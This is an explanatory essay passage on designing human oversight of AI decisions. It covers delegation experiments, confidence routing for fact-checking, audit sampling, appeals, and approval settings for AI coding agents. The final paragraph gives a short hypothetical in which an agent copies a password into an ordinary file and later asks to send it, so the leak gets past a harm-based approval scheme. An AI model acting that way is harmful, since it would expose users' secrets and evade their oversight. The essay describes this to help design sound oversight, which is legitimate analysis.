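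Among fairly easy photographs, participants sensibly delegated the harder ones to the AI more often. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, difficulty had no clear effect on how often participants delegated. In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Advising some of them to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain raised the delegation rate from 13% to 34%, but accuracy only from 74.8% to 76.7%. When software applied the rule automatically, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI's own.

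Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to delegate but couldn't tell which photographs were too hard for them. This is probably part of the explanation, though participants' certainty was a useful guide to their accuracy. Of the photographs they kept, people in the group without advice were right on 87% of those they felt fully certain about and 43% of those they felt least certain about. But they couldn't know whether the AI would do better on a particular photograph, and delegating one that the AI also gets wrong gains nothing.

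In an experiment the researchers added in 2021, some of the 289 participants saw the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 12.0% for those who got no feedback, and were no more accurate. The researchers also added a test with blurred photographs, which reduced the AI's accuracy to 54%. Letting the AI delegate to people would still have raised accuracy by about nine points at the best threshold, although the researchers found that threshold using the same data.

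An AI's errors on one task can also affect how often people delegate a different task to it. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two imaginary crops would need. They had a simple rule for the easy crop and had to learn to predict the hard one from experience. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop to it less often, even though its predictions for that crop were as good as before. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, people delegated the hard one more often.

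The first reaction could be a reasonable guess that an AI with one fault has others. That guess doesn't explain the second reaction as easily, but perhaps people assume that an AI that fails at what they do well specializes in the rest. Either way, adding a weak feature to a good system may change how a company's staff use the features that already work.

### Choosing a design from measured behaviour

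There are too many combinations of thresholds and ways of showing the AI's output for an organisation to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring only how often people are right when they see each probability the AI might give, and tests this approach on fact-checking.

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned more for accurate answers. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of people's answers that are right when they see x. If the AI decides alone and picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide alone when

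max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, it could do no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability of 24%, answering "false" would be right 76% of the time, but people who saw that number were right only about 73% of the time. Based on these measurements, the best design has people judge the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69% and lets the AI decide the rest.

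The researchers used the same measurements to predict how several designs would perform, then tested them that September with 2,000 new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
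| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. The best routing design was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than showing people the AI's probability for every statement. It also cut the time people spent, averaged over all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Dividing the statements between people and the AI therefore improved accuracy, but having both work on the same statement added little.

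The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on what happens to the other cases. The predictions were never off by more than 1.6 points, which suggests the assumption was good enough here. The largest errors were for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. The assumption is riskier when a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, as they do with an X-ray. A hospital that used this method would also need to test the chosen design.

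People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In an analysis not planned in advance, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while weighting the AI's probability correctly would have added 0.1 points. The researchers suggest that professionals, such as the radiologists who gave the AI too little weight when reading chest X-rays, may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

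When the AI is more accurate, the best design sends fewer cases to people. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right about 86.4% of a sample of statements. The share of cases sent to people falls from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9%, and the design's predicted advantage over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. For every 1,000 statements, people would check 139 to produce about four more correct answers than the AI alone. This prediction relies on how people behaved in 2024. The model may also be more accurate than its score, because 12 of 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

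### Audit samples

Under confidence routing, nobody catches the errors an AI makes when its confidence is high. In the example with 1,000 cases, the 800 that skip review include 40 such errors. An organisation can estimate their number by having a reviewer check a random sample. If the reviewer checks 100 of the 800 and finds five errors, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. If the reviewer finds none, it could still be as high as 3%.

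An audit after the decisions have taken effect helps recipients outside the sample only if the organisation reopens similar cases or changes the system. The organisation also has to decide in advance what audit result would make it act. Yorke cites a British government testing framework whose example requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Systems that are right 95% and 85% of the time would probably both pass, although the second makes three times as many errors.

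Reviewers who choose which cases to check may not pick a sample that shows how often the AI is wrong. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Some concentrated on borderline grades, and some on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Checking borderline grades is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can't show the AI's overall error rate. The workshops did not compare how accurate these strategies were.

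### Review on appeal

When a person reviews only contested decisions, the recipients choose which cases go to the reviewer. This can work well if they have information the algorithm lacks, such as that a debt on their record belongs to someone else. To use that information, they need to know that an algorithm was involved and the reasons for its decision. The EU's AI Act provides for complaints and, for certain decisions, a right to an explanation.

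Suppose a lender's algorithm wrongly refuses 40 applicants and rightly refuses 400. Half of the wrongly refused applicants and a quarter of the rightly refused ones appeal, so the reviewer gets 120 cases. If she reverses 16 of the 20 wrong refusals and five of the 100 right ones, she increases the number of correct decisions by 11. The appeals help direct her to the algorithm's mistakes, because 17% of the appealed refusals are wrong, compared with 9% of all refusals.

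Appeals would not help if the people with good cases were the least likely to appeal, perhaps because they lacked time or didn't know they could. And no one will appeal against a loan that the algorithm wrongly approved. A lender that judged its algorithm by successful appeals would miss all of the wrong approvals and, in this example, more than half of the wrong refusals. An audit sample covers both kinds of error.

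### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Its user can approve each action before it happens or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval.

In data Anthropic published in 2026, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is more than 40%, Blockchain News reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

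The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop it. So many users seem to move from reviewing to supervising as they gain experience.

Growing trust may explain only part of the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that because manual approval is the default, some users may just be adjusting the product to preferences they already had. People who dislike the agent's work are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The figures don't show how often users approved a harmful action or interrupted a good one.

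Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so approving every action by hand takes a lot of attention. Letting the AI act without review is risky because small error rates add up. If each of 100 actions independently has a 0.5% chance of going seriously wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

A developer could divide actions by the harm they might do, letting the agent read files and make reversible edits but requiring approval before it deletes data, spends money or sends a message. The agent's confidence alone would be a poor guide, since even a small chance of deleting the wrong database may be unacceptable. Dividing actions by harm can still fail when each step looks harmless. An agent might copy a password into an ordinary file, which needs no approval, and later ask to send that file to a colleague. The user would have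 to open the file to see the password.
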